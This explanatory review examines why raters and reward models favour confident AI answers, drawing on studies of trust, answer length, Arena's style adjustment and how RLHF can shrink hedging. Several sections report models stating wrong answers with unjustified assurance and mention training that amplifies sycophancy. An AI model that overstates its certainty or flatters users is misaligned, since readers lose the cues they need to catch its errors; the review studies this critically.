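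Confidence was also one of the hardest traits to judge. Two of the researchers labelled 101 pairs, and where both thought confidence distinguished the answers, they agreed on the more confident one only 67% of the time, compared with an average of 88% over ten traits. The preference for confidence has the same sign in all three datasets, but its size depends heavily on the judge. When GPT-4o mini judged 1,000 MultiPref pairs, using the experts' choices, the strength for confident statements was 0.21 instead of 0.06. Judges also differed in a comparison of models. Gemini 2.5 Flash rated GPT-5.1 Chat as less confident than GPT-4o, with a strength of −0.12, while Claude Haiku 4.5 rated it as much more confident, at +0.44.

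### Good reasons to reject a hedged answer

"I'm not sure, maybe it's Port Vila" and "I'm not sure I can help with that" both contain a hedge, but only the first gives an answer. A rater who rejects the second may have no objection to hedging. Other hedged answers are vague, or surround a simple recommendation with conditions the user didn't ask about. A researcher who only counts hedging phrases can't distinguish these answers from ones that give a useful warning.

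A hedge can also be a sign that the answer is wrong. Zhou and colleagues asked nine models multiple-choice questions, usually telling them to explain their reasoning, express their certainty or both. Answers that expressed confidence were right 53% of the time, and hedged answers were right 32% of the time. Guessing would give 25%. An accuracy of 53% is far too low to justify that confidence, but a rater who couldn't check the answers would still do better to choose the confident ones.

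Even a rater who ignored tone completely would end up favouring those answers. Suppose a rater always recognizes the correct answer, and tosses a coin when both answers are right or both are wrong. Suppose also that each pair sets an answer with a strengthener, right 53% of the time, against an unrelated one with a hedge, right 32% of the time. The two possible decisive cases are:

- Only the answer with the strengthener is right: 0.53 × 0.68 = 36% of pairs.
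- Only the hedged answer is right: 0.47 × 0.32 = 15% of pairs.

The rater splits the remaining 49% evenly and chooses the answer with the strengthener about 60% of the time. That is a larger advantage than Zhou and colleagues found in the preference data. Real raters are worse at recognizing correct answers, and those datasets contain summaries and conversations as well as factual questions. The calculation therefore can't explain the observed gap, but it shows that a gap of this size could arise even if raters had no preference for confident wording.

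Such choices could still train a model to sound more certain without being more accurate. Dropping "maybe" is easier than finding the right answer, and it makes the model's answers look more like the ones raters chose.

A clean test would show raters three versions of the same answer, one plain, one hedged and one with a strengthener, and ask which they prefer. It would need to include both right and wrong answers and use each wording equally often for both, so that raters couldn't infer accuracy from tone.

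The experiment on openings by Zhou and colleagues controlled wording most tightly, because participants never saw answers whose content could differ. But it measured reliance, and someone who sensibly looks something up after reading "I'm not sure" may still prefer an assistant that gives such warnings. The EMBER test and the experiment by Park and colleagues also kept content fixed or nearly fixed, but they measured judgements of correctness, errors and trust. None of these experiments asked people to choose between two answers that differed only in how sure they sounded.

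## Do longer and more detailed answers have the same effect?

Longer answers have part of the same effect. People trust an answer more when its explanation is longer, even if the extra length doesn't help them tell whether the answer is right. They also tend to rate longer answers higher. But detail can be useful to a reader in ways that a phrase like "I'm certain" can't, so preferring detailed answers is less clearly a mistake.

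An answer's length and its confidence can vary separately. "It's Luganville" is short and confident, while "I think it's Port Vila, a harbour town on the island of Efate, but I'm not certain" is longer and hedged. In practice, though, longer answers are often more confident. The cautious answers in the hidden-instruction experiment tended to be short, and the Arena answers that an AI judge labelled more confident also tended to be longer. Some of the apparent preference for confident answers could therefore be a preference for longer ones, or the other way round.

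### Longer explanations and trust

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, varied length and tone independently. Their 301 participants read questions with an AI model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was correct. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions from high-school to professional level, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. The researchers compared participants' estimates with the model's own confidence, which they calculated from its internal probabilities and did not show to participants.

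In the first experiment, 122 people saw the models' ordinary explanations and estimated how likely the answers were to be correct. For all three models, these estimates had a higher expected calibration error (ECE) than the model's own confidence, a difference Steyvers and colleagues call the calibration gap. On the multiple-choice questions, the gap arose mainly because people overestimated the answers' accuracy. The choice of questions may have contributed. The researchers spread the questions across levels of model confidence, so many were hard for the models, which got only 50% to 63% right. A participant who assumed that AI models are usually right would have overestimated their accuracy on these questions.

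The second gap is in telling right answers from wrong ones. For a randomly chosen right answer and wrong answer, the model's confidence was higher for the right one about 75% of the time with GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, and 78% with GPT-4o. Participants' estimates were higher for the right one 59% or 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The explanations conveyed very little of the useful information in the models' internal probabilities about which answers were wrong.

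A second experiment, with 179 other people, tested what changes their trust. The researchers instructed the models to write that they were not sure, somewhat sure or sure, and to give a long or short explanation. Other answers included the statement of confidence but no explanation. Long explanations had a median length of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34.

Length strongly affected people's estimates, as wording did. Participants were more confident in answers with long explanations than in those with short ones, and more confident in short explanations than in none. But longer explanations didn't make them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their score on the measure above was 54% with long explanations and 57% with none, and the data were about four times as likely if there was no real difference as if there was one. Both scores are low partly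 because the researchers attached "I am sure" and "I am not sure" to right and wrong answers alike.

The answer to each question stayed the same whatever the length of the explanation, so a longer explanation could not make the answer more likely to be correct. This is the best evidence that length can raise trust without good reason. The study controlled tone less well, because telling GPT-3.5 to sound unsure also changed its reasoning. One question asked what two carts have in common just after they collide and stick together, and the right answer was their velocity. GPT-3.5's long, unsure explanation included the objection that the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible if they are stuck together.

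Steyvers and colleagues then examined what would happen if the wording matched the model's confidence, so that "I am not sure" appeared only when its confidence was low and "I am sure" only when it was high. They reused the ratings from the second experiment, keeping only those where the participant happened to have seen the matching version. In this subset, for all three models, the calibration gap was much smaller than with ordinary explanations, and participants were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The researchers tuned the cut-offs between low, medium and high confidence, but report that the results don't depend much on them.

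Matched wording improved participants' estimates but not their answers. On the multiple-choice questions, participants chose their own answer after reading the model's. They agreed with the model 82% of the time, and when they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time, against 39% for the model on the same questions. Their choices did not improve because recognizing that an answer is doubtful doesn't tell someone which answer is right. A rater who compares two answers has an advantage, because the second answer may be the right one.

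### Programmers and ChatGPT's wrong answers

In *Who Answers It Better?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) also studied which answers people prefer, which is different from which they trust. They gave ChatGPT 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, and compared its answers with the human answers that the askers had accepted. They found errors in 52% of ChatGPT's answers and redundant, irrelevant or unnecessary material in 77%. ChatGPT's answers were also longer, averaging 266 tokens compared with 214 for the human answers. These figures describe ChatGPT in 2023 and don't show how accurate current assistants are.

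Twelve people with programming experience, eleven of them students, then compared ChatGPT's answers with the human ones. The researchers used eight of the questions, five of which ChatGPT had answered wrongly, and gave both answers the same formatting. Participants could search the web and run code, but could not look up the question on Stack Overflow or ask ChatGPT. Each participant completed about five questions in 20 minutes.

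In the later version of the paper, participants preferred ChatGPT's answer in 34.82% of cases, or about 20 of the 56 pairs they judged. They preferred the human answers nearly two-thirds of the time. They also rated the human answers more useful and more correct, at 4.41 out of 5 for correctness against 3.21. An early version, which Hosking and colleagues cite, put the share of cases where participants preferred ChatGPT's answer at 39%. In the later version, 39.34% is how often participants failed to recognize a wrong answer as wrong.

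Of the about 20 ChatGPT answers that participants preferred, 77% were wrong. This is weak evidence that participants favored wrong answers, because ChatGPT was wrong on five of the eight questions. If participants had judged each question equally often and ignored correctness, about 63% of the ChatGPT answers they chose would have been wrong, which is only about three fewer wrong answers.

In interviews, ten of the twelve participants said correctness was the main reason for their preferences, and eight mentioned qualities such as conciseness and completeness. Of the six who mentioned the style of the language, four liked ChatGPT's polite, well-structured prose and two preferred the casual manner of the human answers. When asked why they had missed errors, seven participants pointed to explanations that seemed logical and insightful, and to solutions that were thorough and easy to read. Six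 blamed their own lack of expertise, although Kabir and colleagues found no significant link between knowing a topic and catching the errors.

Participants' own explanations are weak evidence that detail caused the mistakes, because people often can't tell what swayed them. On average, they rated ChatGPT's answers only slightly more comprehensive than the human ones (3.98 against 3.89). Tone may have contributed too. In a separate comparison of 2,000 pairs of answers, ChatGPT used 10% fewer tentative words such as "perhaps" and scored 13% higher on a measure of confident, influential language. It did not use significantly more words of certainty such as "always". Its answers sounded surer mainly because they had fewer hedges, and the same kind of difference mattered most in the preference data Zhou and colleagues counted.

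Other developers preferred ChatGPT's answer to the one from Stack Overflow in 203 of 300 ratings in *An empirical study of ChatGPT-3.5 on question answering and code maintenance* (2023). Their preferences correlated only weakly (0.26) with how correct they judged ChatGPT's answers to be. The paper concludes that developers did not base their choices on correctness. That goes too far, because there was still some correlation, but completeness, style and other qualities could have had a large influence.

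### Length and complex language in quality ratings

Hosking and colleagues found that raters' overall quality scores rose with the length of answers until the answers began to repeat themselves, and then fell. The researchers compare this to the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim that a cooperative speaker gives as much information as the situation requires and no more. Wu and Aji found that evaluators rated answers with factual errors more favourably than answers that were too short.

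Raters marked more factual errors in long answers and in the shortest ones than in those of medium length. The result for long answers might be expected, since they contain more claims. A short answer may leave out a detail it needs to be accurate, or it may make a poor impression that leads raters to mark more errors. The plot can't distinguish between these explanations, and it doesn't hold the request or the model constant.

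Complex language can also make an answer appear knowledgeable. Hosking and colleagues expected it to make raters more trusting, as assertiveness did, but raters marked factual errors in complex answers about as often as at baseline. The researchers' own checks found errors in slightly fewer of the complex answers, but the percentages work out to 11 of 59 answers versus 12 of 59 at baseline, too small a difference to show that complex answers are more accurate.

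Raters did seem to miss repetition more often in complex answers. The researchers found it in 15.2% of those answers, three times the baseline rate, but raters marked it no more often than at baseline. This result also rests on few repetitive answers, about nine complex ones and three at baseline. Raters may tire of technical prose and skim it, though the experiment did not measure how they read.

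### How Arena adjusts for length and formatting

The Arena website uses its visitors' votes to rank models with the Bradley-Terry model. In August 2024 the organization then running it added a way to remove some effects of style, which it described in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024). The adjustment covers four features: the length of the answer in tokens, and the numbers of headings, lists and pieces of bold text. For each feature, the difference between the two answers is

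z = (feature of A − feature of B) ÷ (feature of A + feature of B)

The division makes the difference relative. An answer of 40 tokens against one of 20 gives 0.33, while 520 against 500 gives only 0.02. After rescaling these values, LMSYS adds them to the usual formula:

log-odds that A wins = strength of A − strength of B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

The regression estimates the models' strengths and the four style weights (γ) together from the votes. A model's adjusted strength then describes how it would do against a rival whose answers had the same length and formatting.

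Length had by far the largest weight, 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. If the rescaling gives each feature a standard deviation of one, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer than the other would win about 56% of votes between equally strong models. An answer with the same advantage in lists would win less than 51%.

Small advantages of this kind can still reorder a close ranking. Before the adjustment, four of the models below shared sixth place.

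| Model | Original rank | Adjusted for length | Adjusted for formatting | Adjusted for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Formatting seems to matter more here than its small weights suggest. Longer answers tend to have more lists and headings, so adjusting for formatting alone also removes some of the effect of length. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the weight on lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111.

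The four features don't include tone. LMSYS suggested that others could be added, such as words associated with refusals, and Arena's *Sentiment Control* later added emoji and emotional tone, which an AI model rated on a scale from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. But the scale measures warmth rather than confidence, and a cheerful answer can be full of hedges. A plain statement such as "It's Port Vila" would probably count as neutral, and neutral answers lost to every other category except negative.

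Arena still adjusts for style, according to its *FAQ*. But in August 2025 it stopped doing so by default for models that search the web, because style affected votes on them differently. Up to October 2026, Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* lists new corrections, such as one for a bias towards the answer on the left, but none for hedging or assertiveness. A rival leaderboard, described in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025), adjusts for length, formatting and loading time.

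LMSYS warns that its analysis is observational. A step-by-step explanation, for instance, can make an answer both longer and better. If voters prefer the answer because it is better, the regression may still attribute part of that preference to length, and the adjusted score would then understate the model's quality. The change in rankings therefore shows how strongly votes are associated with length and formatting, not how many votes were mistaken.

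AI judges may favor long answers more than people do. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) estimates which answer an AI judge would prefer if both were equally long. This adjustment raised the correlation between the judge's ranking of models and the ranking by Arena's human voters from 0.94 to 0.98.

### Is detail a fair sign of quality?

Detail is a fair sign that an answer covers what the user needs. Someone who asks how to make sloe gin wants quantities and steps, so a single accurate sentence would be little help. Quality scores also fell once answers became repetitive, which suggests that raters value the content of a long answer and not just its length.

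Detail is a poor sign of accuracy because every added claim can be wrong. If each claim in an answer has a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others, an answer with three claims is free of errors 86% of the time, and one with ten claims only 60% of the time. The longer answer may still be better, but it needs more checking, and experiments by Steyvers and colleagues suggest that length makes people more trusting instead. How much this distorts preference data is unknown. Researchers could test this by adding useful detail to some answers and padding of equal length to others, then seeing whether raters prefer both to the short originals.

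Length cannot explain all the evidence on tone, because Park and colleagues kept length almost constant in their experiment and Movva and colleagues adjusted for it in the preference data.

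## Why do people trust a confident answer, and does it serve them?

People tend to trust confident advice because confidence often goes with knowledge. They lose that trust when they learn that a confident adviser was wrong, but raters seldom find out. Readers make better decisions when an assistant hedges its wrong answers and sounds sure of its right ones. Hedging right and wrong answers alike has had mixed effects.

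### The confidence heuristic

The confidence heuristic is the mental shortcut of assuming that a more confident adviser knows more and is right more often. Thomas and McFadyen used the term in 1995, and *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (Price and Stone, 2004) tested it in three experiments. College students compared two fictional financial advisers who estimated how likely each of several stocks was to rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated, and the other was overconfident. The students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser and to believe that this adviser had made more correct forecasts. According to Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001), the advisers judged 24 stocks, and two-thirds of participants would have hired the overconfident one.

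Tenney and colleagues found a limit to this effect in 2007 and 2008, using hypothetical eyewitness testimony. An error damaged a confident witness's credibility much more than a hesitant witness's. People seem to assume confidence is justified until they have evidence about it. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, suspected that the stock experiments gave a different result because participants could judge a witness's calibration more easily than a stock adviser's.

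To test this, they asked people to guess strangers' weights from photographs of the head and shoulders. Participants then saw an adviser's estimate and could revise their own. They earned lottery tickets for accuracy. The researchers invented the advisers, so they could set each one's confidence and accuracy separately. Confident advisers said they were 95% sure on average, and unconfident ones 30%. Accurate advisers named the right ten-pound range for each of the first five photographs, while inaccurate ones missed by two to four ranges every time.

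In the first study, 184 people learned the true weight after each of these photographs. On average, they rated confident advisers as more credible than unconfident ones when the advisers were accurate (4.00 against 3.67), but less credible when the advisers were inaccurate (2.23 against 2.84). Participants also moved their estimates much further towards those of accurate advisers than those of inaccurate ones, but an adviser's confidence made no clear difference to how far they moved.

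In a second study, with 377 people, some participants were told after each photograph how close the adviser had been, some were never told, and some could find out by giving up one lottery ticket per photograph. The table shows how far participants moved towards the advice, from 0 (ignored it) to 1 (adopted it completely).

| Feedback on the adviser's accuracy | Confident adviser | Unconfident adviser |
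|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| For one lottery ticket | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 |

The difference in the first row could be due to chance. Without feedback, confident advisers were far more persuasive, and it made no difference whether they were right.

Confidence also discouraged people from checking. When participants had to pay a ticket for feedback, 53% of those with an unconfident adviser bought it at least once, compared with 35% of those with a confident one. Among people who bought feedback, confident and unconfident advisers were equally persuasive. Among those who didn't, the confident adviser scored 0.83 and the unconfident one 0.42. The buyers may have been more careful people to begin with, so the feedback may not explain the whole difference. A rater who earns a fixed sum per comparison faces a similar choice, because looking up a fact takes time they could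 spend on the next pair.

### Do people dislike uncertainty itself?

An adviser who says "I'm not sure, maybe it will rain" sounds unsure, while one who says "There's a 70% chance of rain" gives confident advice about an uncertain event. *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) distinguishes the two in 11 studies with 4,806 participants. Participants received advice, forecast an uncertain event, and then rated the advice or chose between two advisers.

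Participants judged advisers who said they were "not sure" less favourably than confident ones, as earlier research had found. They did not mark advisers down for giving a range of outcomes or a numerical probability, or for saying one event was "more likely" than another. When choosing between two advisers, they more often picked the one whose advice was uncertain. One exception, according to Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*, was that people disliked it when confident advisers added "probably".

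Gaertig and Simmons (2023) later asked people to choose between an adviser's numerical forecast and their own. Some of the adviser's forecasts came with a confidence interval, a range meant to contain the true value with a stated probability. In all but one of the studies, people chose the adviser's forecast more often when it had an interval, although some differences were not statistically significant.

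These results suggest that raters may object to an assistant that seems ignorant, rather than to doubt itself. That would fit the preference data, where the larger penalties fell on answers that combined doubt with a failure to answer. But the advice in these studies concerned events that nobody could be sure of, where a probability may be the best possible forecast and giving one can show expertise. The capital of Vanuatu, in contrast, is a settled fact, so answering "70% Port Vila" shows that the assistant lacks knowledge it could have had.

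Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, similarly found that people inclined to reflective thinking saw moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones, but the effect disappeared when the situation itself was highly certain. Raters who respect a cautious forecast may therefore still mark down a cautious answer to a factual question.

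### When confidence is worth trusting

Relying on confidence is reasonable as long as right answers sound sure more often than wrong ones do. Suppose an assistant gets half of a set of hard questions right. It writes "I'm certain" in 80% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones, and it hedges the rest. Bayes' rule gives the probability that an answer is right when it contains the phrase:

P(right | "I'm certain") = (0.8 × 0.5) ÷ (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.8

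The same calculation gives 20% for a hedged answer. Suppose a reader gains a point for relying on a right answer, loses one for relying on a wrong answer and scores nothing for looking the answer up. In 100 questions, the assistant sounds sure of 40 right answers and 10 wrong ones. A reader who relies only on these confident answers gains 30 points, while one who relies on all 100 answers scores zero.

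The next table keeps the assistant's accuracy at 50% and changes only its wording.

| How often the assistant writes "I'm certain" | Right when it sounds sure | Right when it hedges | Points from relying on sure answers, per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| In 80% of right answers, 20% of wrong ones | 80% | 20% | 30 |
| In 90% of right answers, 80% of wrong ones | 53% | 33% | 5 |
| In every answer | 50% | no hedges | 0 |

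The assistant has the same knowledge in the last row as in the first, but its tone no longer helps readers decide what to check. A reader who still takes "I'm certain" to mean 80% accuracy now overestimates its accuracy by 30 percentage points. That rule worked well before, and only feedback or outside knowledge could show the reader that it has stopped working.

The percentages in the second row are close to the 53% and 32% that Zhou and colleagues measured. But the models they tested mostly used strengtheners and hedges because the researchers asked for them. With an ordinary request, only 5% of answers contained either. The other 95% were plain statements, so users could not rely on such wording to tell which of them were right.

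An answer's general tone seems to be a poor guide to how certain the model is. Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 assess political statements that professional fact-checkers had already rated. They compared how assertive its explanations sounded with its internal certainty, which they estimated separately, and found the two only weakly related. When the model's internal certainty was low, its explanations sounded considerably surer than was justified.

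### Raters seldom learn whether an answer was right

Human advisers often have a reputation, and a client who loses money can switch to another adviser. A rater usually compares two answers, submits a choice and moves on to another request, with no later feedback on whether the confident answer was wrong. The next pair may also come from different models, so the rater often can't learn any one adviser's record. This resembles the no-feedback condition in the weight-guessing study, where confidence had its largest effect.

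Experiments with AI assistants confirm how much feedback matters. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had students answer 30 two-choice questions, many of them about physics or probability. Each student then discussed five of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer as persuasively as it could. For some students, the model argued for the right answer in all of the first four conversations, and for others it argued for the wrong answer in all four. In the fifth conversation, it always disagreed with the student.

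In the third experiment, the fifth question was one the student had answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95%. The researchers randomly chose which students would learn the right answer after each conversation.

| Assistant's record in the first four conversations | Talked the student out of the right answer, with feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
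| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

Students who received feedback learned to resist the assistant that had misled them. Those without feedback did not, and the difference between 38% and 48% is small enough to be chance. But feedback didn't protect everyone, and students who had seen the assistant answer correctly four times were the most likely to accept its wrong answer to the fifth question.

In an earlier experiment without feedback, the fifth question was one the student felt unsure about. An assistant that had always been wrong persuaded 89% of students, compared with 90% for one that had always been right. Students later rated how often the assistant had been wrong, and gave the one that was always wrong a somewhat higher score (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale). They apparently had some sense that it was less reliable, but they followed it anyway.

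Knowing the subject gave students some protection against wrong answers. The first conversation was always about a question the student felt confident about. In the first two experiments combined, when the assistant disagreed with students on that question, it persuaded 84% of them if it was right and 57% if it was wrong. Raters who know a topic may likewise be better at resisting wrong answers. Jones and colleagues did not vary the assistant's tone, so their results show what happens without feedback but not how much confident wording added.

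### A trivia game with confident and hedged answers

In the experiment on openings by Zhou and colleagues, people relied on both plain and strengthened openings about 90% of the time. The researchers then turned the task into a game to test whether people could learn how well an assistant's wording predicted whether it was right. In each of 50 rounds, participants saw a question about a capital and the full answer from an AI agent called Marvin, which included a strengthener or a hedge. They decided whether to rely on the answer or look it up later, and then learned whether they had decided well. The scoring was the same as in the Bayesian example above. Half of Marvin's answers were wrong, so always relying on them would earn nothing.

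The researchers recruited 25 people for each of three versions. In the first, answers with strengtheners were always right and answers with hedges were always wrong. Participants made the right decision 97% of the time. After about 20 rounds, they relied on 99% of the answers with strengtheners and about 1% of those with hedges.

In the second version, Marvin also gave five wrong answers with strengtheners during the first 20 rounds. About a third of its confident answers in those rounds were wrong, but participants relied on 81% of the confident answers overall and 73% of the wrong ones. They made the right decision 76% of the time. In the remaining 30 rounds, Marvin's wording matched its accuracy perfectly again, but participants' score rose to only 86%.

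The third version had the opposite fault, with five correct answers hedged. This did more harm at first, and participants made the right decision only 66% of the time in the early rounds. But they recovered completely, reaching 98% in the later rounds.

The confident errors probably did lasting harm mostly by making people trust good answers less. In the last 30 rounds, every confident answer was right and every hedged one was wrong, so participants could go wrong only by looking up a confident answer or relying on a hedged one. People in this version relied on hedged answers somewhat more often than the comparison group (9% against 3%), but that seems too little to explain the whole loss.

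Two features of the game make its results look better than users of a real assistant could expect. No real assistant can identify exactly which of its answers are wrong, and the researchers removed the lowest-scoring 20% of participants to exclude people who weren't trying, which may have raised the scores in all three versions. "Lasting" here means 30 rounds, so the game can't show whether trust would have recovered after more.

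### Hedges that don't match accuracy perfectly

In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of hedges that carry no information about accuracy. In the study, 404 people answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most of them saw responses from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on half the questions. They could also use any other source. For two groups, the search engine hedged a random half of its answers. One group saw first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and the other saw impersonal ones such as "There is uncertainty, but it seems".

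People who saw first-person hedges were less confident in the system's answers and agreed with them less often than people who saw no hedges. They also got more questions right, apparently because they followed fewer wrong answers. Impersonal hedges had similar but weaker effects, which were not statistically significant. The difference between the two kinds of hedge could also be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't establish that first-person hedges work better. Kim and colleagues report that first-person hedges improved accuracy, although Poelitz and colleagues cite the experiment as showing that hedges reduced reliance without improving accuracy.

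Random hedges probably helped because the search engine was no better than a coin toss on these questions, so people gained whenever a hedge sent them to a better source. Suppose that someone who checks a question independently gets it right 70% of the time. A hedge that makes the person ignore the system and check raises accuracy from 50% to 70% if the system is right half the time, but lowers it from 90% to 70% if the system is right 90% of the time. The result of Kim and colleagues therefore supports hedging by unreliable assistants, but is weak evidence about random hedges from a good one.

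The puzzle study by Poelitz and colleagues shows how much the effect of hedging depends on which answers are hedged. Only 36.4% of the placements that participants judged were right, and the accurate hedges appeared on about half of the wrong ones. The table separates the effect of describing the piece from the effects of accurate hedges and of hedges based on the system's own uncertainty.

| Message | Accepted right placements | Accepted wrong placements | Right decisions | Rated chance that the placement was right |
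|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual message | 79% | 78% | 43% | 78% |
| With a description | 79% | 57% | 56% | 67% |
| With a description and accurate hedges | 74% | 36% | 67% | 56% |
| With a description and the system's own hedges | 60% | 50% | 54% | 62% |

The column of right decisions is calculated from the published acceptance rates. A decision counts as right if the participant accepted a right placement or did not accept a wrong one.

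The description alone produced about half of the total improvement, without changing how confident the system sounded. It gave people something to compare with the instruction. Adding accurate hedges to the description gained another 11 points, while adding the system's own hedges made little difference.

Placements chosen for a hedge based on the system's own uncertainty were wrong 69% of the time, barely more than the 64% for all placements. When a correct placement was hedged, acceptance dropped from 87% to 49%. People took the hedges seriously, so badly placed ones led them to reject good placements. In the ratings Steyvers and colleagues collected, wording that matched the models' internal confidence helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, but those models' confidence was a better guide to accuracy than this system's uncertainty.

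### Wrong advice and the willingness to say "I don't know"

Advice can also change whether people admit they don't know something. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 participants, who were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. Participants could always decline to answer, and some could also consult an AI model, Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers had chosen the questions to mislead the model, and its answers were nearly always wrong.

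In one of the first experiments, people without the AI model declined to answer 44% of the questions, while those who could consult it declined only 3%. Across the experiments without money at stake, the share of correct answers fell from 27.5% without the model to 9.2% with it. Some participants must have given up answers they would otherwise have got right. Confidence rose from 29.6 to 75.9 out of 100 in the experiment that measured it. People behaved in much the same way when the advice appeared without their asking for it.

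Paying people for accuracy helped a little. The researchers offered some participants ten cents for each right answer and deducted ten cents for each wrong one. When every question came with a reminder of this, participants with access to the model consulted it on 4.5 questions out of six instead of 5.3. They got 16% of the questions right instead of 11%, and declined to answer 8% instead of 2%. People without the model declined 41% under the same incentives. The researchers had predicted that access to AI would weaken the effect of money on how often people declined, but the data did not support this.

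Marcoccia and colleagues did not compare confident answers with hedged ones, so any answer might have had this effect because it gave people something to write down. The advice was also almost always wrong, which is not typical, since stronger models such as GPT-5.5 often answered all but the hardest question correctly. Still, the experiments show that people can prefer a wrong answer to none even when they lose nothing by declining to answer. If raters do the same, an assistant that says "I don't know" will lose comparisons to one that guesses.

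### Where raters' preferences and readers' interests diverge

Preferring a confident answer generally serves people when the answer is right. If an assistant knows that the capital of Vanuatu is Port Vila, a hedge only makes the reader check it needlessly. When the assistant is wrong, a hedge such as "I'm not sure, maybe it's Luganville" may save the reader from an error, but a rater who doesn't know the capital will think it less knowledgeable than a confident answer.

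In the puzzle study, for example, participants thought the same placements were 78% likely to be right when they read the usual messages and 56% likely when they read messages with accurate hedges. The group that read the hedges made far better decisions. Training the system to maximize these ratings would have taught it to write the usual messages, which left people unable to detect its mistakes. However, participants rated the placements, not the messages. If they had seen both versions side by side, they might have preferred the one that warned them.

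Better wording could reduce the conflict, but the evidence on which wording works best is mixed. In Gaertig and Simmons's studies, people marked down advisers who said they were "not sure" but accepted those who gave probabilities or ranges. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, "I'm not sure, but" was the hedge that most clearly helped readers. The phrase may lower people's trust in the source, which would explain both why they dislike it and why it helps them, since they then look elsewhere. Probabilities might please raters and still warn readers, but Kim and colleagues did not test them, and ratings of advice don't show which wording leads to better decisions.

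Raters also judge an answer before anyone has acted on it, while readers may later find out that it was wrong. Preference data normally record only the raters' early judgement. In the second weight-guessing study by Sah and colleagues, people who never learned the true weights gave confident advisers an average credibility rating of 3.54. People who did learn them gave confident advisers who had been wrong every time a 2.39, the lowest rating in that condition.

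## How does a taste for confidence get into the reward signal?

In three published tests, reward models gave lower scores to answers that expressed doubt. Raters' choices are one likely source of this bias, but they can't directly explain all of it, because part of the bias concerns numerical confidence scores, which raters seldom saw. Some AI models that stand in for raters also penalize hedging heavily. Training can multiply the effect of even a small penalty.

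### How a small penalty can grow

Suppose the reward for an answer is its quality minus a fixed penalty, d, if the answer contains a hedge. In the Bradley-Terry model, the size of d follows from how often raters choose a plain answer over a hedged one of equal quality. If plain texts beat hedged ones 54.5% of the time, as the counts by Zhou and colleagues suggest, then

d = log(0.545 ÷ 0.455) ≈ 0.18

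Maximizing reward minus the β-weighted penalty on drift has an exact solution: multiply each answer's original probability by e^(reward ÷ β), then rescale the results so that they add up to one. For two answers that differ only in a hedge, everything except the penalty cancels:

odds of a hedge after training = odds before × e^(−d/β)

*BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) gives the same kind of multiplier for any feature that raters favour. With β at 1, the odds of a hedge are multiplied by 45.5/54.5, the ratio of the raters' choices. With β at 0.1, they are multiplied by that ratio ten times. The table starts from a model that hedges 30% of its answers.

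| β | Odds of a hedge multiplied by | Hedging rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.84 | 26% |
| 0.1 | 0.17 | 6.6% |
| 0.05 | 0.027 | 1.2% |
| 0.01 | 0.000000015 | practically zero |

Researchers do use values this low. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) set the coefficient to 0.01 or 0.05 in reinforcement learning and to 0.01 in DPO.

The table's figures are calculated rather than measured, and they rest on several assumptions. The calculation treats the whole 54.5% as a reaction to hedges, although hedged answers often have other faults. It also assumes that the reward model learns the penalty exactly and applies it equally to every answer, that hedged and plain answers are otherwise equally good, and that the starting model hedges at the same rate on every question. If a developer rescales the rewards, the same β has a different effect. The formula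 gives the result of training to the optimum, but real training usually stops earlier.

A fixed penalty also removes useful warnings along with needless ones. Suppose the starting model hedges half of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. At a β of 0.1, these rates fall to 14% and 2%. A hedge would still be a sign of a likely error, but six out of seven wrong answers would have no hedge.

Training could reduce hedging even if no rater disliked it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses how training strengthens a different habit, agreeing with the user. According to the summary in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), the first change in behaviour depends on whether the starting model's agreeing answers earn more reward on average than its other answers. By the same reasoning, training would reduce hedging if the hedged answers were simply worse, for example because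 they were vaguer. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* also calls the earlier evidence on sycophancy mostly observational, because it often can't separate the effects of the reward and the training algorithm.

### What happens when researchers plant a bias

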